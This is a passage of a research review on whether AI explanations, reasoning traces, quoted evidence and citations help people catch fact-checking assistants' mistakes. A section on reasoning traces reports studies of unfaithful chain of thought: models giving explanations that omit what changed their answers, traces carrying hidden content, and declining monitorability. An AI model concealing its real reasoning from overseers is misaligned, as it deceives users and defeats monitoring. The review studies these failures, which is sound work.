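where *p* is the assistant's accuracy, *V* is what the person gains from a right answer instead of a wrong one, and *c* is the cost of checking. This assumes that checking always reveals a mistake and that the person can then find the right answer. If an assistant is right 80% of the time and a right answer is worth 50 cents, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, it is worth only 2.5 cents. An explanation reduces overreliance when it lowers *c* enough to change the decision.

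Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account by giving 731 people mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI picked an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only its answer, while others also saw its path. Whenever the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the first experiment, people who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on small ones. Showing the path made no detectable difference on small mazes, which people could solve quickly themselves. On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), showing the path reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. The researchers had expected it to help on medium mazes too, but found no effect there.

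In the second experiment, the AI described its path in words, such as "left, up, right", instead of drawing it as a line. The two versions contained the same information, but people who read the directions accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the line, and did no better than people who got no explanation. Following the words through the maze apparently took too much effort to be worthwhile.

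A third, exploratory experiment marked the mistake by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. But a real assistant could only mark its mistake if it knew where it had gone wrong, and then it could correct the answer instead.

In the fourth experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last experiment, people valued explanations more when the explanations were easy to follow and when the mazes were harder.

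These results show that an explanation on its own does not have to increase overreliance. They apply only partly to fact-checking, because a maze contains everything needed to check the path, so checking it carefully always helped. When ChatGPT wrote that Joe Torre ranked third, readers could not see the mistake in the text and had to know the answer or look it up. An explanation that states a false fact may look just like one that states a true fact, so reading it more carefully will not help.

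### Easy and hard decisions

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found what looks like the opposite pattern. At LMU Munich, they asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. A simple classifier suggested an answer, and half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had counted most for and against it.

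The researchers were interested in 14 biographies that the classifier got wrong. Each participant judged nine of them without help and the other five with the classifier's suggestion, mixed in with 14 that it got right. To measure difficulty, the researchers used the share of unaided participants, *a*, who chose the most popular answer:

difficulty = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

With five professions to choose from, difficulty runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when people guess at random (*a* = 0.2). The biographies' difficulty ranged from 0.1, where about 92% of people agreed, to 0.66, where about 47% did.

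People accepted fewer of the classifier's mistakes on easy biographies when they saw highlights. The advantage shrank as the biographies became harder, and on the hardest ones people with highlights may have accepted slightly more mistakes. The researchers had expected highlights to make no difference on easy decisions.

The evidence for this pattern is moderate. The change with difficulty was statistically significant for how often people accepted wrong suggestions (*p* = 0.039), but not for how often they chose the right profession (*p* = 0.118). At every level of difficulty, people agreed with the classifier's wrong answers more often when they saw its suggestion than when they worked alone, whether or not the suggestion came with highlights.

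Difficulty means different things in the two studies. A large maze takes longer to solve, but it has one clear answer that anyone can reach with enough effort. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but several professions seem plausible, and more effort may not settle which is right. Drawing a path through the maze saves people work, whereas highlighting the word "patients" does not tell them whether the biography describes a physician, a surgeon or a psychologist.

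The verifiability argument can explain both results if people can verify an answer only when they would recognise the right one. However, *In Search of Verifiability* classed word highlights as explanations that do not allow verification, and they still helped on the easy biographies. This result is harder to explain with the cost-benefit account. If a decision is already easy, an explanation saves little effort, so it should make little difference, as Vasconcelos and colleagues found with small mazes. Perhaps people normally skim past an AI's mistake even on easy cases, and a highlight on an obviously irrelevant word makes them look again.

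The book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment fit the same pattern, because explanations helped there when the AI made mistakes that most people could have avoided on their own. Zhang and colleagues suggest using highlights for jobs such as content moderation, where a person supervises large numbers of mostly easy decisions. People who ask an assistant whether a claim is true usually face harder decisions, since they would have less reason to ask if the answer were obvious. Unlike highlights on the claim's own words, a written explanation can at least give them a fact to look up.

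## Showing the model's reasoning trace

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is text the model writes before its verdict. The model then generates the verdict from the question and the trace together, so the trace can affect the verdict in a way that an explanation written afterwards cannot.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reasoning trace can reveal what changed a model's answer when the model's own explanation does not. The researchers inserted short pieces of made-up reasoning into the traces of three models, which then continued as if they had written the insertions themselves. The insertions reliably changed the answers. When the researchers asked the models to explain the changed answers, in the most extreme cases over 90% of the explanations left out the inserted reasoning and gave unrelated grounds.

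Developers train models to reason at length to make their answers more accurate, not to persuade readers. Chen, Gao and Liang point out in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) that traces naturally include self-checks, inconsistencies and signs of uncertainty, which might help people recognise a wrong answer. In the tea-bag case, for example, a trace might have included some doubt about the words "but not all tea bags", even though the finished explanation supported "true".

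Users of commercial products often see only a summary of the trace. Fernandes and colleagues note that GPT-5's full traces are not released, and that ChatGPT typically puts its summary in a menu that users can open. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) gives two reasons for keeping raw traces private: competitors could train their own models on them, and they sometimes contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. Raw traces can also be hard to read. When OpenAI published extracts from the traces of some misbehaving agents, it printed "plain-language interpretations" beside them. A summary is easier to follow, but it may omit the hesitation that made the trace worth reading.

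### Testing whether a trace is faithful

A trace is faithful if it reports what produced the answer. Suppose an assistant finds a careful fact-check and a popular blog, and rates a claim true because of the blog. A faithful trace would mention the blog's influence, so a user who distrusts the blog could discount the verdict. If the trace discusses only the fact-check, that user has no reason to doubt the verdict.

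Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which a trace can be unfaithful. No single test detects all of them.

| Problem | What happens | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | The question already determines the answer, and the trace only justifies it. | Plant a cue that changes the answer, then look for the cue in the trace. |
| Scaffolding | The model needs the extra computation that comes with writing a trace, but the words do not describe that computation. | Alter the trace and see whether performance suffers as expected. |
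| Hidden content | The choice or order of words carries information that a human reader would not notice. | Reword the trace without changing its apparent meaning and see whether performance drops. |

Researchers often test whether a trace is complete by planting a cue in the question. For example, they might add a note to a multiple-choice question saying that a user who is usually right believes the answer is B. If the model's answer changes to B but the note doesn't appear in the trace, the trace has left out something that affected the answer.

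Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran a test of this kind on 11 models in December 2025, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Only 20.7% of the models' step-by-step answers mentioned the hint. This figure overstates the problem because it includes answers the hint did not change, and leaving out a hint that had no effect does not make reasoning unfaithful. In one case, a tag marked a wrong definition of GDP as "verified", and the model gave the right definition without mentioning the tag. Mehta also detected mentions by matching keywords, and tested step-by-step answers that models wrote on request, which may differ from the traces that reasoning models produce before answering.

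Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, used a stricter test on 15 models that anyone can download. They asked about matters of opinion, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and planted information about the user's views. A trace can mention those views once and then argue for the user's side as if on the merits. The researchers therefore looked for a stated decision to tailor the answer to the user, and calculated

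unrecorded influence = *F* × (1 − *R*)

where *F* is the share of answers that followed the user's preference and *R* is the share of those answers whose traces recorded the decision. If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of their traces record the decision, the unrecorded influence is 20%.

The same text stating the preference appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output, where search results would appear. In all 15 models, unrecorded influence was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the preference came through a tool. It was also higher in most comparisons when the model had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when it read a summary.

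Verification assistants get most of their evidence through tools, so this result is a reason for caution about their traces. But the planted information concerned the user and had no bearing on which side was right. A trace might record that the model relied on a news report and still omit that it adapted its verdict on a political claim to the user's views. This risk is clearest for assistants that can read a user's old chats or email.

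Gema and colleagues also measured how much traces help detect such tailoring. They had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the conversations and rate how far each answer had been tailored. With the traces, its discrimination score was between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The traces added at most 0.02 to this score, and they made no detectable difference when the preference came through a tool. A person skimming a trace would probably not benefit much more than the model did.

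Telling models to be more open does not reliably work. When Mehta instructed them to report any hints, they reported hints in 68.2% of the questions that contained none. In a separate comparison on questions with misleading hints, their accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%. Gema and colleagues told models to name the source of each relevant piece of information and say how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between tools and user messages in seven models, but in four of them it did so mostly by increasing unrecorded influence from the user's message.

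Traces from the newest models may be even less informative. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a model's misbehaviour from its trace. GPT-6 Astra can also do many more tasks without writing a trace, and has more control over what its traces contain. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its traces remain legible. However, Anthropic's internal tests find less unfaithful reasoning in more powerful models, though they still find some. As of October 2026, no leading developer had published results from a full set of faithfulness tests.

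These measurements mostly concern safety monitoring. Like an explanation, an unfaithful trace can still be useful to people checking a claim if it contains something they can look up. But they cannot assume the evidence was clear just because no doubt appears in the trace.

### Logic problems with and without a trace

Fernandes and colleagues expected traces to make people more accurate and better at judging their own performance. Their 559 participants solved ten logic problems with an AI's help. One group saw only the AI's answers, another also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw a full trace before each answer.

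| Measure | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full trace, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems participants thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Calibration bias | +0.189 | +0.222 | +0.265 |
| Area under the confidence curve | 0.586 | 0.587 | 0.562 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.296 | 0.342 |

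The clearest comparison is between the first two groups, which both used GPT-5. Summaries raised trust by about a fifth of a point, but people who saw them solved no more problems and were no better at telling which of their own answers were right. They were slightly more overconfident, though that difference could be due to chance.

People who saw full traces solved 0.72 fewer problems than the answer-only group but thought they had solved just as many, so they overestimated their scores the most.

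The length of the trace may not be the cause, because this group's experience differed in two other ways. First, the group used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, because GPT-5's full traces were not available. The researchers chose problems on which both models scored five out of ten, but the models may write differently and make different kinds of mistakes. Second, participants had to press a button after the trace to see the answer. Fernandes and colleagues argue that this should have helped by letting people form their own view first. It could also have hurt, since anyone who skipped the button had to work out the model's answer from a long text.

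Participants' accounts suggest that some relied on the AI for their answers. Anyone who copied all its answers would have scored 5, and the full-trace group came closest to that score. In that group, 35% described the AI as their main source of answers, compared with 28% of those who saw summaries. Only 21% said they worked out an answer before comparing it with the AI's reasoning, compared with 29% of those who saw summaries. Another 10% found the trace a burden, including one who asked the model to "dumb it down".

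Both kinds of trace also made the AI more enjoyable to use, and people who enjoyed it more overestimated their scores more. When the researchers accounted for enjoyment, trust no longer clearly predicted overestimation. They suggest that people mistook a smooth, engaging interaction for a sign that they were doing well. However, the link between enjoyment and overestimation is a correlation, and enjoyment and trust were too closely related to separate cleanly.

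Participants could find a mistake in the trace using only the logic problem itself, but this took effort, and they had no quick way to confirm an answer. A trace that quotes a web page could be easier to check if the page is one click away. Fernandes and colleagues propose testing whether people need an outside check like this for traces to improve their calibration.

### When the user knows something the AI does not

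Users sometimes have information that an assistant lacks, like the shopkeeper who knows what happened in the robbery. Chen and colleagues tested whether visible reasoning makes people neglect such information. Their 752 participants played hiring managers and earned 7.5 cents for each correct hiring decision.

Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A statistical formula that gave personality fit the most weight determined the correct decision. Participants studied ten past decisions, then judged 20 candidates using only education and experience and another 20 using all three ratings. The researchers told participants that the AI never had the personality rating. For each candidate, participants made their own choice, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final choice.

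| Measure | No reasoning shown | Brief reasoning | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI when both had the same ratings | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement when only the participant had the personality rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the personality rating, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

All three groups used the extra rating, since they agreed with the AI less and became much more accurate. But people who saw the AI's reasoning still followed the AI about four points more often than those who did not, and gained two to three points less from what they knew. Longer reasoning had about the same effect as brief reasoning.

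The difference in gains may overstate the harm. When people and the AI had the same ratings, the AI was more accurate, so following it more often slightly improved people's decisions. Groups that saw reasoning therefore started from a higher level and had less room to improve. Agreement rates also don't measure how many accepted recommendations were wrong. Palod and colleagues did measure this when they compared traces with two-sided explanations.

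The researchers also streamlined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning, as commercial products do, instead of showing participants the raw trace. The longer version followed three lines of reasoning that all ended at the AI's recommendation, and the brief version kept only the first. Both resembled an explanation written to support a verdict, so they are a poor test of whether the doubts in an unedited trace would make people more careful.

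The hiring experiment is relevant to fact-checking mainly when the assistant's evidence is incomplete. Participants knew exactly what the AI was missing and still gave its advice too much weight. People using a verification assistant often won't know whether its search covered what they know, so they may defer to it more. But a witness to an event has firmer knowledge than a rating out of five provides, and may defer less. A trace about a news story may also include a name or date that the user knows is wrong. The experiment did not test whether people notice such mistakes, because the AI's reasoning about candidates contained no outside facts to look up.

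### Flawed steps and confident wording

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed each of 68 participants six answers to factual questions, with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning was sound for three answers and contained deliberate mistakes for the other three. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed reasoning first placed Miami in California, then on the Atlantic, and concluded correctly that it is not on the West Coast.

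Participants accepted 94% of the answers that came with sound steps and 86% of those with flawed steps. These rates probably don't indicate overreliance. The answer about Miami was right, so participants were correct to accept it, and the same was probably true of every question. Sun and colleagues took one answer to each question from a fact-checking dataset and paired it with both sound and flawed reasoning, although they do not state outright that all the answers were correct.

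If the flawed steps were paired only with correct answers, the flaws did not help people avoid any wrong answers. They increased underreliance by eight points, because some people rejected a correct answer after seeing a bad argument for it. An experiment would also have to pair flawed steps with wrong answers to test whether the flaws help people catch those answers.

Sun and colleagues also varied how confident the reasoning sounded by ending it with a sentence that expressed certainty, a sentence that expressed doubt, or neither. Participants accepted 96% of answers after a confident sentence, 91% with neither and 84% after a doubtful one. The added sentence made a bigger difference to acceptance than an error in the reasoning did, even though the researchers had added it regardless of whether the reasoning was sound.

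Revealing doubt in a trace may not help people judge the verdict. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, hesitant wording helped people because it matched the model's actual confidence. If hesitant wording is just as common in traces that lead to right verdicts as in those that lead to wrong ones, showing it will make people more sceptical of both.

The study detected no difference between showing the reasoning at once, after a delay and only when participants pressed a button. With 22 or 23 people in each group, it could have missed a moderate effect. Every group had access to the reasoning, so the study cannot show whether people would have accepted fewer answers without it.

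### What users say about visible steps

Many of Sun and colleagues' participants said they used the reasoning to check the answer. One liked being able to see "where the bad information was coming from", and another would not trust an answer after finding an error in one of its steps. Yet participants accepted most of the answers with flawed steps. They may have missed the flaws, or noticed them and sensibly decided the answers were right anyway.

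People's reports of how carefully they think are a weak guide to how well they judge. In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, participants who said they did more to plan, monitor and evaluate their thinking overestimated their scores slightly more than others did.

In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026) watched 22 people check an article about films with a browser extension called FYI. Participants could use an automatic checker, a chatbot, a table of the underlying data and a charting tool. The automatic checker let them view its steps as it clarified the claim, ran code on the data, drew a chart and gave a verdict with its reasoning.

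Six participants said they trusted the AI more when they could see how it worked. One preferred the automatic checker because its visible steps made it feel "more controllable". Twelve said their trust grew when different tools agreed and fell when they didn't. The participants were university-educated and used AI often, so other people might take less interest in the steps.

The researchers had planted six claims in the article and decided the right verdict for each. Across 79 verdicts on these claims, the automatic checker was right 71% of the time and participants 76%. On the two misleading claims, the checker was right 41% of the time and participants 52%. The study did not test a version of the checker that hid its steps, so it cannot show whether seeing the steps made people more accurate.

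Most of the mistakes concerned a claim that audiences universally prefer serious stories, a conclusion drawn from the true statistic that dramas have the highest average rating. A checker can calculate that average correctly and show every step, but the user won't see the problem unless they also ask whether the conclusion follows from the average.

Participants often went beyond the steps that the AI showed them. On 55 occasions, they used the chart tool after running the automatic checker. One participant also read the code that the chatbot had written to analyse the data. Because the computer ran this code to get the result, a reader who understands it knows how the chatbot arrived at its number. A reasoning trace written in prose, however, may not show how the model actually reached its verdict.

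## Showing evidence and sources

Quoted evidence can help users even when the assistant's account of its reasoning is unfaithful, because someone else wrote the quoted passage and users can compare it with the claim themselves. Jain and colleagues tested this by showing different parts of one assistant's output to different people. They measured people's accuracy separately for claims the assistant got right and claims it got wrong.

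### Ten ways to show one fact-check

The claims were 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters judged each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority's judgement as correct. In the first wave, 475 online workers checked the sentences and could search the web but not use the assistant. The workers' majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual workers and 87.7% for the assistant.

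On the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, however, people's majority answer was more accurate than the assistant's (71.3% to 60.5%). Having people judge only these sentences raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then asked whether the assistant could help people with the low-confidence sentences. The assistant was less accurate than people on these sentences, so it might have made their accuracy worse. The researchers divided participants into ten groups of about 72, one that worked without the assistant and nine that saw different parts of its output. The table compares each assisted group's accuracy on the 280 sentences with the unassisted group's.

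| What people saw | When the assistant was right | When the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | Higher (79.3%) | No clear change (64.0%) |
| Verdict | Higher | Lower, but possibly by chance |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Evidence and explanation | Higher | Lower, but possibly by chance |
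| Evidence, explanation and confidence | Higher | Lower, but possibly by chance |
| Evidence, explanation and verdict | Higher (86%) | Lower |
| Evidence, explanation, verdict and confidence | Higher (84%) | Lower |
| Two outputs with opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Every display with quoted evidence also included the search results. People who saw only the quotes and search results did better than people without help when the assistant was right, and no worse when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 67.3% for people without help.

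Adding an explanation and a verdict helped people most when the assistant was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. People who saw both, but not the confidence level, scored 69.8% overall. This implies they were right on about 45% of the sentences the assistant got wrong, about 16 points below people who had no help.

People were better at telling the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones when they saw evidence, but not when they also saw its explanation and verdict. Working alone, they reached the assistant's verdict on 71% of the sentences it got right and 38% of those it got wrong, a gap of 33 points. With evidence, the gap grew to 43 points. With evidence, explanation and verdict, it was about 31 points, so people mostly moved towards the assistant's answer whether or not it was right.

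A verdict with a confidence level caused clear overreliance, while a bare verdict did not. But the difference between the two displays may be small, because at least one of the three results marked "possibly by chance" in the table only just missed the usual threshold for significance. Still, showing the confidence level did not protect people from overreliance, even though the level was low for all of these sentences.

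The assistant's evidence could help even when its verdict was wrong, because the assistant sometimes found good passages and misjudged them, as in the tea-bag case. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the verdict was right and did not check whether the evidence was sound, so we can learn little from their result about what happens when the passages are misleading.

The assistant seems to have helped by choosing which passages to quote. People who saw the search results without these quotations did no better than people who had no help, and they spent longer on each sentence than any other group.

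The evidence for the overall gain is moderate (*p* = 0.023). If none of the nine displays had any effect and their comparisons with no help were independent, at least one result that strong would still turn up about 19% of the time. The evidence display was also not clearly better overall than the displays that added an explanation.

### Practised raters

To make the combined system more accurate, Jain and colleagues gave the evidence display to 264 people and took the majority vote on each low-confidence sentence. The majority was right 84.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the unassisted majority in the first wave. Because these sentences made up only 15% of the set, the 13-point gain raised the combined system's accuracy only from 89.3% to 91.3%.

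Some of that gain probably came from practice. People from the earlier experiments could join this one, whereas the unassisted ratings came from the first wave. When unassisted people from the same pool repeated the task later, they averaged 74.1% on the low-confidence sentences, compared with 75.1% for individuals who had the evidence display in the 91.3% experiment.

Those later ratings came from a third wave, with about 470 people in each of four groups. By then, many had practised on the earlier waves and on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Without help, they judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first wave. Showing them evidence no longer made a detectable difference to their accuracy. The fullest display, with explanation, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The combined system was 90.3% accurate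 with unassisted people, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with the fullest display.

People with practice may have stopped benefiting from the evidence display because they had learned to find good passages themselves. All the groups could search the web, so the display mainly saved them work. But practice did not stop people from following a wrong verdict that came with an explanation.

Paying people more for accuracy did not prevent overreliance either. In another set of experiments, Jain and colleagues doubled the pay of people who got at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus made unassisted people more accurate on the sentences the assistant got wrong (67.1% rather than 61.4%), but people who saw evidence, explanation and verdict still did clearly worse on those sentences than people without help. Higher pay did reduce overreliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues,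 but in those experiments careful checking always revealed the mistake.

Most people who use a verification assistant have not practised for hours, so in that respect they are more like the less experienced participants. But even those participants had completed a tutorial and passed a quiz, and the researchers had told them to value quality over speed. Someone who asks a chatbot about a post while scrolling has less reason to read several passages before deciding.

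The comparison of ten displays also covers only sentences on which the assistant was unsure, and displays that show more may do better on other sentences. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate assistant, evidence alone would lead to more accurate judgments than evidence with an explanation and verdict only if the assistant were right less than about 74% of the time. The assistant was right on 87.7% of the full set. At that rate, people would score about 77% with evidence alone and 81% with the explanation and verdict as well.

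The third wave partly supports this estimate, because it covered all 1,918 sentences and some fuller displays beat evidence alone where the assistant's confidence was high. But the assistant did better alone on those sentences, so people would have done best by accepting its verdict. For doubtful claims, the best choice was to show the evidence and withhold the verdict, at least for people with little practice.

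### Evidence with and without an explanation

Warren and colleagues gave every participant access to the evidence and varied only the explanation. The 208 participants judged eight claims each, including the windmill and tea-bag claims, and the assistant was right on four. Everyone saw the assistant's verdict and certainty score, and could click buttons in the same window to read two passages of evidence. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of what had raised or lowered the assistant's certainty, and a third received no explanation.

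The researchers first planned to ask participants whether each claim was true. In a small trial, however, participants read the evidence and largely ignored the assistant, since they could answer without it. The researchers therefore asked participants to choose between using the assistant's verdict and doing more research, and gave them at most five minutes per claim.

| What the assistant showed besides the evidence | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
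|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The type of explanation made no detectable difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts. The study could have missed a small effect, and people who read explanations of the verdict did use slightly more of both. But it would probably have detected an increase in overreliance as large as the one Jain and colleagues found.

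Explanations did reduce how much people read. Without one, 83% of people opened every passage, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. People apparently read the explanation in place of some of the evidence. This did no measurable harm here, perhaps because the explanations quoted or summarised the passages and most people still opened at least one passage. With a longer list of sources, a user who relied on the explanation might never open a passage that contradicts it.

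Some participants used the two together. One wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic". People who trusted the assistant less said they used the evidence more, although the link was weak (*r* = −0.29). They may have read the evidence because they were suspicious, or become suspicious after reading it.

Every group could open the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much the evidence itself helped. Evidence on that question comes from Jain and colleagues and from a small study by Si and colleagues, in which people with retrieved passages followed fewer wrong verdicts than people with explanations. Choosing "more research" is also a weaker response than deciding that a verdict is wrong. Participants sent about a quarter of the right verdicts for more research, which would take up an ordinary user's time.

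The researchers removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat all the passages as reasonably reliable. Many participants complained about this, and some tried to guess the sources from the format and language. Some trusted passages more because they contained statistics. A real assistant would normally name its sources, which could improve or worsen people's judgements.

### How often people open links

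Most products link to evidence on other websites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) examines how often people follow such links, using the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. About 18% of the participants' Google searches produced an AI Overview.

Two smaller studies recorded what people did while judging chatbots' answers. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ChatGPT their own questions and rated their trust in the replies. Some replies had numbered citations, and hovering over a number showed a web address. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots.

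The table also includes the experiment with Theta and an earlier one about health questions, both by Kim and colleagues. Warren and colleagues cite them for comparison.

| Study | What people could open | How often they did |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Links cited in Google's AI Overviews | About 1% of visits |
| Kim and colleagues, health questions | Links | About 7% |
| Ding and colleagues | Web addresses, by hovering | 9.8% of answers with citations |
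| Ouyang and Narechania, for ChatGPT | Links | About 12% clicked, 22% hovered |
| Kim and colleagues, Theta | Links | 22–28% of the time |
| Warren and colleagues | Passages in the same window | 64% of participants opened every passage |

People opened passages in the window far more often than links, although the studies counted different things. Warren and colleagues suggest that evidence inside the task took less effort to open, that explanations pointed people to it, and that fact-checking may have seemed more important than answering questions. Importance is unlikely to be the main reason, since people rarely opened links even for health questions. Ouyang and Narechania's students also seldom clicked, though they were told to evaluate accuracy. None of these studies randomly assigned people to see either links or the same passages in the window, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

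The Google figure is the most realistic and probably the least specific to fact-checking. Many of those searches would have been for shopping, navigation or facts that nobody doubted. Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three links in each AI Overview, and collected the overviews in April, after the browsing took place, so some links may have changed.

The same data suggest that AI Overviews discourage reading more generally. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview and 16% of visits to pages without one. These differences remained when the researchers controlled for search wording and individual habits, but people may still search differently when they want a quick answer.

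If only 1% of users open a link, reading the source can lower acceptance of wrong verdicts by at most one percentage point, even if all of them spot the mistake. Any larger effect of links must come from users who see the links but don't open them.

People's own reports give a more favourable picture. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly. About 95% said they verified answers some of the time, most often by looking for more information online. Reviewing the chatbot's sources was also common. These answers are consistent with the browsing data, because someone who checks one answer in a hundred also checks some of the time.

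The researchers also interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29. One said they would probably not open a source when in a rush, because it meant extra work. Participants preferred designs that showed the relevant excerpt and connected it to a specific statement in the answer. Such designs would make a link more like the display that people opened in the windmill experiment.

### What citations do to trust

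A citation can make an answer look better supported even to people who never open the link. One interviewee said a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this effect with 4,927 participants representative of US adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. Only some answers had reference links, and some of those links were broken or made up.

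Links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Invalid links had as much effect as valid ones. The increase was larger among people with less education.

The higher trust was not necessarily a mistake. Li and Aral changed the links, not the text, so an answer with an invented link could still be accurate. Participants trusted the same text less when they believed AI had produced it than when they thought it was ordinary search results, so links may have offset some undue distrust. But the links could not have helped people decide which answers to trust, since invented links raised trust as much as real ones.

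In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people did distinguish to some extent between good and bad citations. The replies had zero, one or five citations. Some people saw citations to relevant pages, while others saw citations drawn at random from other people's questions. Average trust on a scale from 1 to 10 was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance.

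Ding and colleagues report that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their estimates suggest that the effect of random citations was small. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random ones by about 0.13. They also analysed roughly ten ratings from each person as if each rating came from a different person, which makes all these differences look more certain than they are.

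People who checked a random citation trusted the answer no more than people did when answers had no citations (7.55 and 7.73), but they did not become more suspicious of the chatbot's later answers. People also gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked, but they may have checked because they already doubted the answers.

The two experiments' results may differ because of how easily people could spot a bad link. The random links in Ding and colleagues' study were often about another subject, which users could notice by hovering over them. An invented link that matches the subject looks normal until someone clicks on it.

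In Ding and colleagues' study, even the relevant citations did not show where the answers had come from, because ChatGPT wrote each answer first and the researchers then searched Google for related pages. Real assistants can also attach sources after writing an answer.

When people compare whole answers, irrelevant citations can count in an answer's favour. *Search Arena* (2025) describes a platform where users vote between two answers from models that search the web. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning votes almost as strongly (0.27) as citations that supported the text beside them (0.29). Citations that contradicted the text had no clear effect.

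Experts may judge citations more carefully. In *SciArena* (2025), where researchers vote on answers about scientific literature, voters preferred citations that were relevant and attached to the right statements. According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), people judging research answers preferred fewer and more varied citations, and marked answers down when the citations in the text did not match the reference list. These judges know the literature and look for such faults, whereas someone checking a rumour may not. Votes also reflect the rest of the answer, so they are only indirect evidence about citations.

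A citation may not be a sign that an answer is accurate. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots and found no clear relationship between how often they cited sources and how often they were right. Gemini 3 Pro cited a source in 84.7% of its answers and was 93.7% accurate, while GPT-5 cited one in 97.8% and was 85.0% accurate. Six chatbots are too few to rule out a relationship.

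When nearly all of a chatbot's answers have citations, users may learn very little from seeing one. Even if every GPT-5 answer without a citation had been wrong, seeing a citation would have raised the chance that an answer was right only from 85.0% to 86.9%. To learn more, users have to read the source.

This helps explain why links reduced overreliance in the Theta experiment, where some people read the linked pages, while in Li and Aral's experiment links only raised trust. Li and Aral also did not test whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones.

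### Source icons and confidence labels

Warren, Eser and colleagues showed each of 5,151 US adults who used AI a single screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was correct in half of the experimental conditions and incorrect in the other half. The incorrect medical answer recommended starting on 500 mg twice a day, when the correct starting dose is 100 mg.

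The answer came either with no indicator or with one of five: a label for high or low confidence, the same information in a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot before the researchers told them whether the answer was right.

Before participants knew whether the answers were correct, they rated the accuracy of correct answers only slightly higher than that of incorrect ones, at 3.78 versus 3.63 on a five-point scale. Answers with source icons alone averaged 3.79, but no two indicators differed clearly in rated accuracy. Confidence labels and source icons led to slightly more trust than percentages did. Ratings for answers with an indicator often did not differ from ratings for answers without one.

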